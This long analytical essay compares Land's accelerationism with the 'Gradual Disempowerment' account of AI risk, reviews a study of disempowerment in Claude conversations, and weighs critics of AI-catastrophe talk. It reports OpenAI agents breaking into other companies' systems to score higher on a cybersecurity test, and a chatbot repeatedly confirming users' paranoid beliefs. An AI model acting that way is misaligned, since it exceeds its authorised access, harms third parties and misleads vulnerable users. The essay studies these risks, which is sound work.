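Land answers that anything able to keep acceleration going must "by essence" be capital. A socialist state that automated its whole economy would therefore count as capital too, so he has ruled out left accelerationism by definition rather than by argument. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani makes a similar but broader complaint about positions constructed so that no reason can count against them. Deleuze and Guattari had left open a way out of capitalism, but Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* explains that Land insists there is none.

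The word has since spread to people with little interest in French philosophy. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, describes far-right attackers who use it for violence meant to worsen social conflict. By 2022 some people in Silicon Valley were promoting "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which aims to remove political and moral checks on technology, especially AI. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "You cannot out-accelerate me." It also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants "the techno-capital upward spiral" to continue forever, as he writes in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

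Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint", according to Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, and Andreessen's spiral is recognisably Land's feedback loop. But he calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, whereas in Land's theory nobody's deliberate efforts matter much. He also leaves out Land's ending, in which "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Noys says that e/acc borrows from science fiction as well as from Land, and aims to spread human consciousness, "or whatever replaces that consciousness", through the universe. Replacing human consciousness fits Land's theory better than spreading it. A free-market economist could make the same practical demand for fewer rules without drawing on Land or Deleuze.

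### Gradual disempowerment

Some AI safety researchers describe a similar loop and fear it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on economics, political science and theories of cultural evolution, and cites neither Land nor Deleuze. In its scenario, people would lose control of the institutions they live under even if every AI system did what its user asked. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a machine that seizes power, often after deceiving people.

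Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. A supermarket chain, for example, is aligned with the public to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly through deliberate pressure, such as shopping elsewhere, going on strike or voting for food-safety laws. But the chain also needs cashiers, drivers and customers with wages to spend, so it would have to serve people to some degree even without that pressure. The researchers suspect that this need for people matters more, and that it is overlooked because no one has seen an economy or a state without it.

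In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work. If AI can do that work too, a firm that insists on human decisions will be slower and more expensive than its competitors. Some of the effect could come before AI is able to do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend years learning it, so fewer people can do the job and buyers have more reason to use AI. In a simplified model adapted from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers could not rely on the early rise as a guide to later wages.

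The cultural argument uses an analogy with parasites. Ideas and customs need people to carry them, and one that ruins its carriers tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without having to keep any community alive. The researchers' early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is a good example of a pattern that spreads partly because models reproduce it easily, but it is weak evidence that culture can spread without people, because users posted the conversations and journalists wrote the stories.

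Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI with a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, workers earn 60 of them, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent. It collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. If half the workforce stops work for a year in protest, the government loses 9 units, or 30 per cent of its revenue, even before profits fall. Now suppose that AI triples output to 300 while wages shrink to 15. The government collects 90 units, only 4.5 of them from wages, and the same protest costs it 2.25 units, or 2.5 per cent. The government could easily afford to pay workers the 45 units they have lost. They would be as well off as before but would have very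 little power to make the government keep paying.

Redistribution solves the economic problem by making everyone depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Other links between the systems can make things worse. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the resulting laws help them earn more. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains influence over what they believe, including about the government itself.

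### The same loop, welcomed and feared

Both theories describe a loop that rewards whatever keeps it growing and gradually stops needing people. Land treats capital as a single intelligence that does the optimising, while Kulveit and colleagues describe no single optimiser. In their account, firms want profit, states want security, users want convenience, and those who hold back lose ground to those who don't.

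No person intends the result in either version. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* fits what *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes as gradual loss of control, an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. But Land gives the process a purpose of its own, while Kulveit and colleagues can explain every step by the purposes of ordinary people. A manager wants to cut costs, a minister worries about a rival country, and a man with an AI girlfriend wants other people to accept the relationship.

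Land welcomes the outcome because he does not measure it by human welfare. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be a catastrophe for people to lose their influence permanently, even if they stayed comfortable. Someone could accept Land's entire forecast and take it as a reason to join the safety researchers.

Land also thinks nothing can stop the process, because decisions take time and acceleration uses the time up. A public conversation about it, he writes, would begin "just in time to be too late". The safety researchers' proposals, which are all thermostats in Land's terms, include taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. The researchers expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since each one reduces profit and gives companies a reason to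 get round it. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether. The left accelerationists' plan has the same weakness as redistribution, because a public body that ran a fully automated economy would need its workers no more than a private owner would.

### Whether anyone is still choosing

An economy is not an agent, because it has no beliefs and signs no contracts. When people say that "the market" got rid of the dispatchers at a freight company, a particular manager did it. This is a serious problem for Land, whose theory depends on capital being something that acts.

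This problem is less serious for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only competition. Suppose two freight companies offer the same service, but one keeps its human dispatchers at an extra cost of 5 per cent. Its owner can keep paying them, but its customers can accept the cheaper quote. The researchers cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that people can make uncompetitive choices locally and temporarily, but that economic and military competition constrains the overall result.

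Governments can impose the same rules on every competitor at once. Factory owners who employed children could say that their rivals left them no choice, until legislatures banned the practice. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country with strict rules on AI may fall behind one without them. That reply is stronger for freight, where a foreign company can offer the same service for less, than for criminal trials, where a country can insist on human judges without losing much trade.

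The idea that institutions look after people because they need them also has a mixed record. The Congo Free State needed villagers' labour and took it by force. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse. Conversely, Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the oil was found. This suggests that people can keep their rights after losing the leverage that won them, if they secure those rights early enough.

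Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society hardly reacts in these scenarios. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters' union fought for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects people who lose work to AI to organise against those whose livelihoods depend on AI companies. He expects many of the people who lose work to be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

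He is right that a single worldwide slide is unlikely. He is less fair about resistance, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length how checks might fail. His examples also partly support their argument. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact often didn't last, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them. A strike threatens an employer less as the alternatives to the striking workers improve, so these cases are better evidence for acting soon than for expecting society to correct itself later.

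### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, later joined two Anthropic researchers to look for disempowerment in real AI use. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In one severe pattern, users suspected that people were plotting against them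 and Claude repeatedly confirmed it. In another pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next one.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The other two kinds were rarer. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

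Such small percentages are sensitive to error. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on the four-level scale a rating one level off could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

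Among more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

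Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average. Those who had adopted a distorted belief were also more approving than average, while those who had acted against their own values were much less approving, often because they regretted it. A developer that trains on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse while giving users what they like. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this kind of incentive.

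The study measures how individuals rely on a chatbot, which Sharma and colleagues distinguish from the more permanent and structural loss in the earlier paper. A woman can understand her situation perfectly and act on her own values, yet still have no job and no influence over her government. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Yet AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the software conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated safest might well be a good place to start studying how institutions come to need fewer people.

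Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it, and if they also defer to the AI, more and more important work could stop reflecting anyone's values. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need figures like those Kulveit and colleagues propose collecting, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would have to come from companies and governments, because chat transcripts do not contain them.

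## Who gains from talk of AI catastrophe

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from AI companies. A commentator in the online magazine Flux thought it fair to ask "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer the commentator gave is that executives find it far easier to point to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm AI already does.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf turned this suspicion into a claim about power in their introduction to a journal issue on AI. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power", which they say computer scientists cannot name in their own publications. Critics who apply this idea to warnings of catastrophe usually make several claims at once: that the warnings draw attention away from present harms, make products look powerful,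 bring in rules that favour the largest companies, and spread an ideology. These claims are independent, and each needs its own evidence.

### Whether doom distracts from present harms

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

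Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the argument that talk of extinction reduces help for people whom AI harms now. According to this argument, such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. They find most of these links weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content while extinction was in the news, and funding for AI ethics organisations continued.

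They concede some trade-offs. Removing racist text from training data, for example, may do little to stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. A critic who distrusts interested parties should therefore check the paper's evidence, but the Californian laws exist regardless of who cites them.

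Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had another 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect answers.

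In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought AI more likely to cause. In the first experiment, people who read them even rated AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

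One exception came in the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. In the larger third experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all the effects were zero, three or four tests would be expected to pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance, so a result that fails to recur deserves little weight.

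The experiments do not show what happens inside institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk at nine out of ten, but a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. To test that claim, researchers would have to track budgets and staff to see, for example, whether a regulator that opened an office for extreme risks moved people there from its discrimination team.

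Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The two companies suffered harm of the kind that safety researchers had been predicting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training.

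### Making a product sound powerful

An executive who warns that a product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product works. Quartz counted twelve uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and suggested that the essay was partly a "positioning statement". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That statement would work as marketing. It is also true, so "hype" is the wrong word if it means exaggeration, though a company can still profit from an accurate warning.

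The linguist Emily Bender thinks the exaggeration starts with the name. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says the term has been a marketing device from the beginning. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, because they needed a label that would tie together very different problems and set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics. People now use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match faces and write text. Bender argues that the shared name makes these separate systems, built for separate purposes, look like a single thing that can learn flexibly.

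She is right about the items on her list, since a program that plays Go cannot transcribe an interview. Her point is weaker against the general models of late 2026, because one model can write software, prove theorems and read images, whatever it is called. But many warnings would be better if speakers said which technology they meant, as she demands. A person who fears that "AI" will kill everyone may have in mind a tool that helps a terrorist design a virus, or a team of agents that nobody can switch off. These dangers call for quite different precautions.

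Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) objects to saying that an AI system "decided" something, because this draws attention away from the organisation that built or deployed it. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* quotes Amodei as saying of the July breach that a "swarm of agents essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective". Rehak would presumably want OpenAI to be the subject of that sentence. This is a sensible rule for assigning blame. But Rehak also argues that AI systems are tools whose purposes people set from outside, and this account omits the alarming fact that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Engineers have to describe what the agents did in order to prevent it, and doing so doesn't stop a court from holding OpenAI liable.

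Some catastrophe scenarios do not make a product look good. In gradual disempowerment, for instance, people lose influence even though every system does what its user asks.

### The ideology behind the warnings

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think that the warnings and the race to build AI come from one family of beliefs. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements:

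- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings radically through technology
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people
- cosmism, which adds the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason better
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good
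- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who do not exist yet.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. It argues that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

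In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres traces transhumanism back to eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted people they considered superior to have more children, and some imagined creating a species beyond humanity. From the 1970s, genetic engineering suggested a way to do this without controlling who had children, and modern transhumanism took shape around 1990. Torres gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of the overlap between movements, since he took part in the extropian movement, has close ties to effective altruists and helped to found longtermism. Torres, a former longtermist, says that "doomers" and accelerationists want the same future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

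Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives. They can have that argument because both assume that AI will transform the world soon and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared faith in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises a similar concern that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

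Torres fears that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions who might be born later. Brennan replies that the real disagreement is about facts, and the arithmetic supports this. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction at 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so someone who believes that number doesn't need longtermism to make the risk a priority. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected deaths would be eight, and only the trillions of future people could make it a priority.

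The history of eugenics may explain why some people want to build AGI, and it gives readers a good reason to watch for contempt towards disabled people in what those people write. But like any genealogy, it has no bearing on whether agents will obey a shutdown command. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres do make one claim about the systems themselves, that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This goes too far, because testers can find particular faults in a general system even if they can't try every use of it, and a company can then decide not to release it.

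#### How the ideas spread

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give a more sociological account in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied four ways that people who worry about AI form a community: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career to reduce the danger from AI. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Eventually she realises that people like her are shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

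In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's projects through a fund that collapsed with his company. Gebru says in the Truthdig discussion that effective altruists put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic.

Much of this would also describe economists, who have their own conferences, funders and habits of thought. It becomes a problem if outsiders mistake agreement within the community for independent confirmation. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

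*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With a hundred forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. People who read the same forums and attend the same conferences may well have errors as closely related as that. The formula applies equally to a hundred sceptics who read one another, and it cannot show in which direction either group is wrong.

#### Stories that governments act on

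Scholars of science and technology call a shared picture of the future a "sociotechnical imaginary". Sheila Jasanoff defined these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes how such a picture can sustain itself. It cites a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. A government that believes AI is inevitable invests in it, then needs the investment to pay off, and so has a reason to keep promising the same future.

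Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction, expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. Andreessen promises in his manifesto that technology can solve every material problem, and he treats regulators as an obstacle. DAIR, a research institute in the critical camp, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the course of AI as settled, including the critical scholars, some of whom think its harms run too deep for reform.

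The critics' own examples count against this claim. People who campaign for an "off switch" or defend a right to refuse evidently think governments can still choose. A manifesto is also weak evidence of what a whole camp believes. The critics are more convincing when they explain how each story makes one policy look like common sense, whether international control, deregulation or refusal.

### The calls for a slower pace

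Warnings of AI catastrophe could help large companies by prompting rules that cost smaller competitors a larger share of their revenue. If a law required every AI developer to pay for a safety audit costing $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company would have a reason to support the law even if its executives sincerely believed in the danger. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

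Rules meant to prevent catastrophe do not have to favour the leading AI developers. A Californian bill aimed at only the largest models would have put most of its costs on those developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. He also objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

AI companies that want to slow down may ask for the same rules as companies that want to burden their rivals, because a developer that slows down alone loses customers. Readers therefore can't infer a company's motive from its call for regulation. The details of the proposed rules are better evidence, especially who has to pay and whether the rules bind the leading companies.

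The events of 2026 provide a test. Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing to open AI laboratories to independent evaluators, create a common standards body, and negotiate an international agreement that would include China. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call.

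The capture thesis predicts this quite well. Industry leaders asked for common standards, and a worldwide slowdown would tend to keep their own companies at the top. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, questioned whether the leaders' motive was "purely altruistic" and said the companies should pace themselves without seeking government intervention, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*.

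Other details fit less well. Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar commitment. Neither waited for a law that would bind their rivals. Hosting a few evaluators costs a rich company little, but they may find things it would rather keep private. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". If he had been spreading alarm to raise the company's valuation, this would have been a good time to sell shares. He may have had other reasons to wait, and he told Fortune that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public.

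On 14 September Trump declared the danger a hoax. Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and comparing the warnings with those about climate change. He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and told people not to "kill the Golden Goose". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A theorist of regulatory capture would answer that they expect the rules to bankrupt other companies. But his reaction is awkward for the view that talk of catastrophe gives companies control of policy, since four of the most powerful people in the industry had agreed in public and the president dismissed them within two days.

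OpenAI's training pause after the July breach is also hard to reconcile with the view that safety is only talk, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up. But the company paused only after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, when continuing would have been hard to defend. Altman had already said in a July podcast that Axios quotes that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adjust, so his support for Amodei in September was not a sudden change of view.

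The promises to admit evaluators are weak evidence of capture, because a voluntary promise does not keep any start-up out of the market. They are much more consistent with the prediction in the socialist essay in Links that the companies' measures would "most likely remain formal" and serve to absorb public anxiety. A good test of that prediction will be whether an evaluator can delay a release.

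### What a motive can show

Suppose an executive who profits from alarm would warn of catastrophe 95 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should multiply a listener's odds of danger by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose an engineer would resign in protest 10 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 1 per cent of the time if it were not. Her resignation should multiply the odds by ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a profit motive can make the executive's warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger. The motive is still no reason to think that AI is safe.

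Many people who warn of AI catastrophe have no financial stake in AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026, saying they were "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Torres, who rejects the whole TESCREAL outlook, supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research, according to Brennan. Ahmed and colleagues would point out that a person can depend on a community's grants and approval without owning any shares. That is a fair reason to look for evidence from outside the community, such as the breach at Hugging Face.

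The critics can reply that none of this answers their question. They ask what effects the talk has, and a true statement can do harm. If health officials correctly warn of a dangerous flu and a hospital responds by cancelling cancer screening, a patient who asks why screening had to stop, and who decided it, is not denying that the flu exists. Similarly, a critic can grant that agents may escape control and still ask why the panels that advise governments about it include executives but not the people who rate chatbots' answers for $15 an hour.

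This is a good reply, but the critics must still eventually consider whether the warnings are true. How much screening the hospital should cancel depends on how many people the flu will kill. A critic who thinks governments spend too much effort on catastrophe relies on some estimate of how likely it is, even if she never states one.

The critics' own arguments also affect public opinion. Most of the critics want stricter regulation of AI companies, whereas Trump questioned the companies' motives while attacking calls for regulation. But a voter who had often heard that executives talk about catastrophe to sell software might have found it easier to believe that the danger was a hoax.

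## Why the two literatures rarely settle a disagreement

Some critics study the effects of talk about catastrophe, and some safety researchers study the danger itself. The two groups could use each other's findings but seldom do, partly because they rarely work together.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences held since 2020, then used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that concerned either field. A paper that mentioned reward hacking, for example, scored a point for safety. They then used the papers' scores to assign each author to a field. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same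 field. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

But the method produces some of this separation. It assigns a paper's keywords to all its authors, so each joint paper makes them look more alike. An author whose papers all count as safety cannot have written with one whose papers all count as ethics, because their joint paper would have to count as both. Any collaboration across the camps must therefore include someone who has written both kinds of paper. Fifty-one per cent of authors with two or more papers had done so.

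Roytburg and Miller also write that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their data concern authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from one camp to the other and found that 88.1 per cent ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so it mostly reflects a few prolific people having a great many co-authors. Another result is better evidence of distance. They could connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs within five co-author steps, a real but modest gap from the 21.5 per cent they could connect after shuffling.

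None of this measures the distance between safety researchers and readers of Foucault. Critical theory is one of the sources of AI ethics, but researchers at computer science conferences are much more likely to measure bias in a lending model than to cite Lyotard. The study also leaves out journals, where many of the critics publish, and preprints, where much safety research first appears. The distance is probably greater than the one Roytburg and Miller found. However, co-authorship misses some of the influence between fields, because people can learn from the work of researchers they have never written with.

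### What each side accepts as evidence

Suppose a government plans to let an AI agent interview asylum seekers. A critic traces how officials came to treat a consistent story as a sign of honesty, and describes a woman whose story kept changing because torture had damaged her memory. A safety researcher runs 10,000 simulated interviews and counts how often the agent departs from its instructions. The researcher will want to know how common the woman's case is, while the critic will ask who wrote the instructions and whether any of the simulated applicants had survived torture.

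A single case proves that a failure can happen, and a history may explain why nobody looked for it, but neither shows how often it happens. The simulation does, but only for failures that its designers thought to count.

Safety researchers have a further difficulty, because they often need to show that something will *not* happen. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 per cent level, which includes any *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is at least 0.05. Ten thousand simulated interviews without a failure are therefore compatible with 300 failures in a million real ones, even if the real applicants resemble the simulated ones. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a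 billion flight hours. He does not think alignment researchers can calculate a similar figure, since they have no long record of accidents and the systems keep changing. They have to supplement their tests with arguments, as the critics do.

People who disagree about AI systems that nobody has built have only arguments to go on. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disputes about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include prominent AI researchers and executives. They had language models break each guest's reasoning into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments. The last column of this table leaves out any disagreement that would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

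| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. This is fairly encouraging, because research can narrow disagreements about causes, and events eventually show whether forecasts were right, though waiting to find out would be dangerous in this case.

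The results depend heavily on the language models' judgment. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, and the models had to supply them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they were checking the extraction, so their review is weaker evidence that the models classified the disagreements correctly.

A more serious limitation here is that the method registers a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. A critic who asks what entitles LeCun and Yampolskiy to decide how much risk is acceptable contradicts neither of them. The podcast's arguments about AI companions are a closer parallel, since only 26 per cent of opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82 per cent for existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, argued that conversation with AI can reduce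 loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same good as human company, though he did not dispute the improvements she had measured. More measurements of loneliness would not have changed his mind, and more safety tests are unlikely to persuade a critic who objects to the agent's purpose.

### Why domination is wrong

Even if the critic and the safety researcher agreed on every fact about the asylum agent, the critic would still have to say what was wrong with it. Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, argued that Foucault could not say what was wrong with domination. He called for resistance, but she asked, "Why ought domination to be resisted?" She still admired his histories and thought they had shown that medicine, schooling and family life were political.

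Fraser considered three explanations of what moral standards, if any, Foucault relied on. He might have given up moral standards altogether and used "domination" only to describe who is winning a struggle. But describing who is winning gives no reason to join either side. He might have rejected only the liberal standards of rights and legitimate authority and relied on others, but she could find no sign of what they were. Or he might have relied on the liberal standards, since the prisons in *Discipline and Punish* seem wrong because they treat people as things to manipulate. In that case he contradicted himself, because he tended to describe those standards as instruments of domination.

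Fraser traced part of the confusion to the word "power". Foucault used it both for the rules that make conversation possible and for the coercion of prisoners. People need such rules, but it does not follow that they need coercion. Critics of AI have the same problem when they call both a spelling checker and a police database exercises of power, because readers cannot tell from this which one to oppose.

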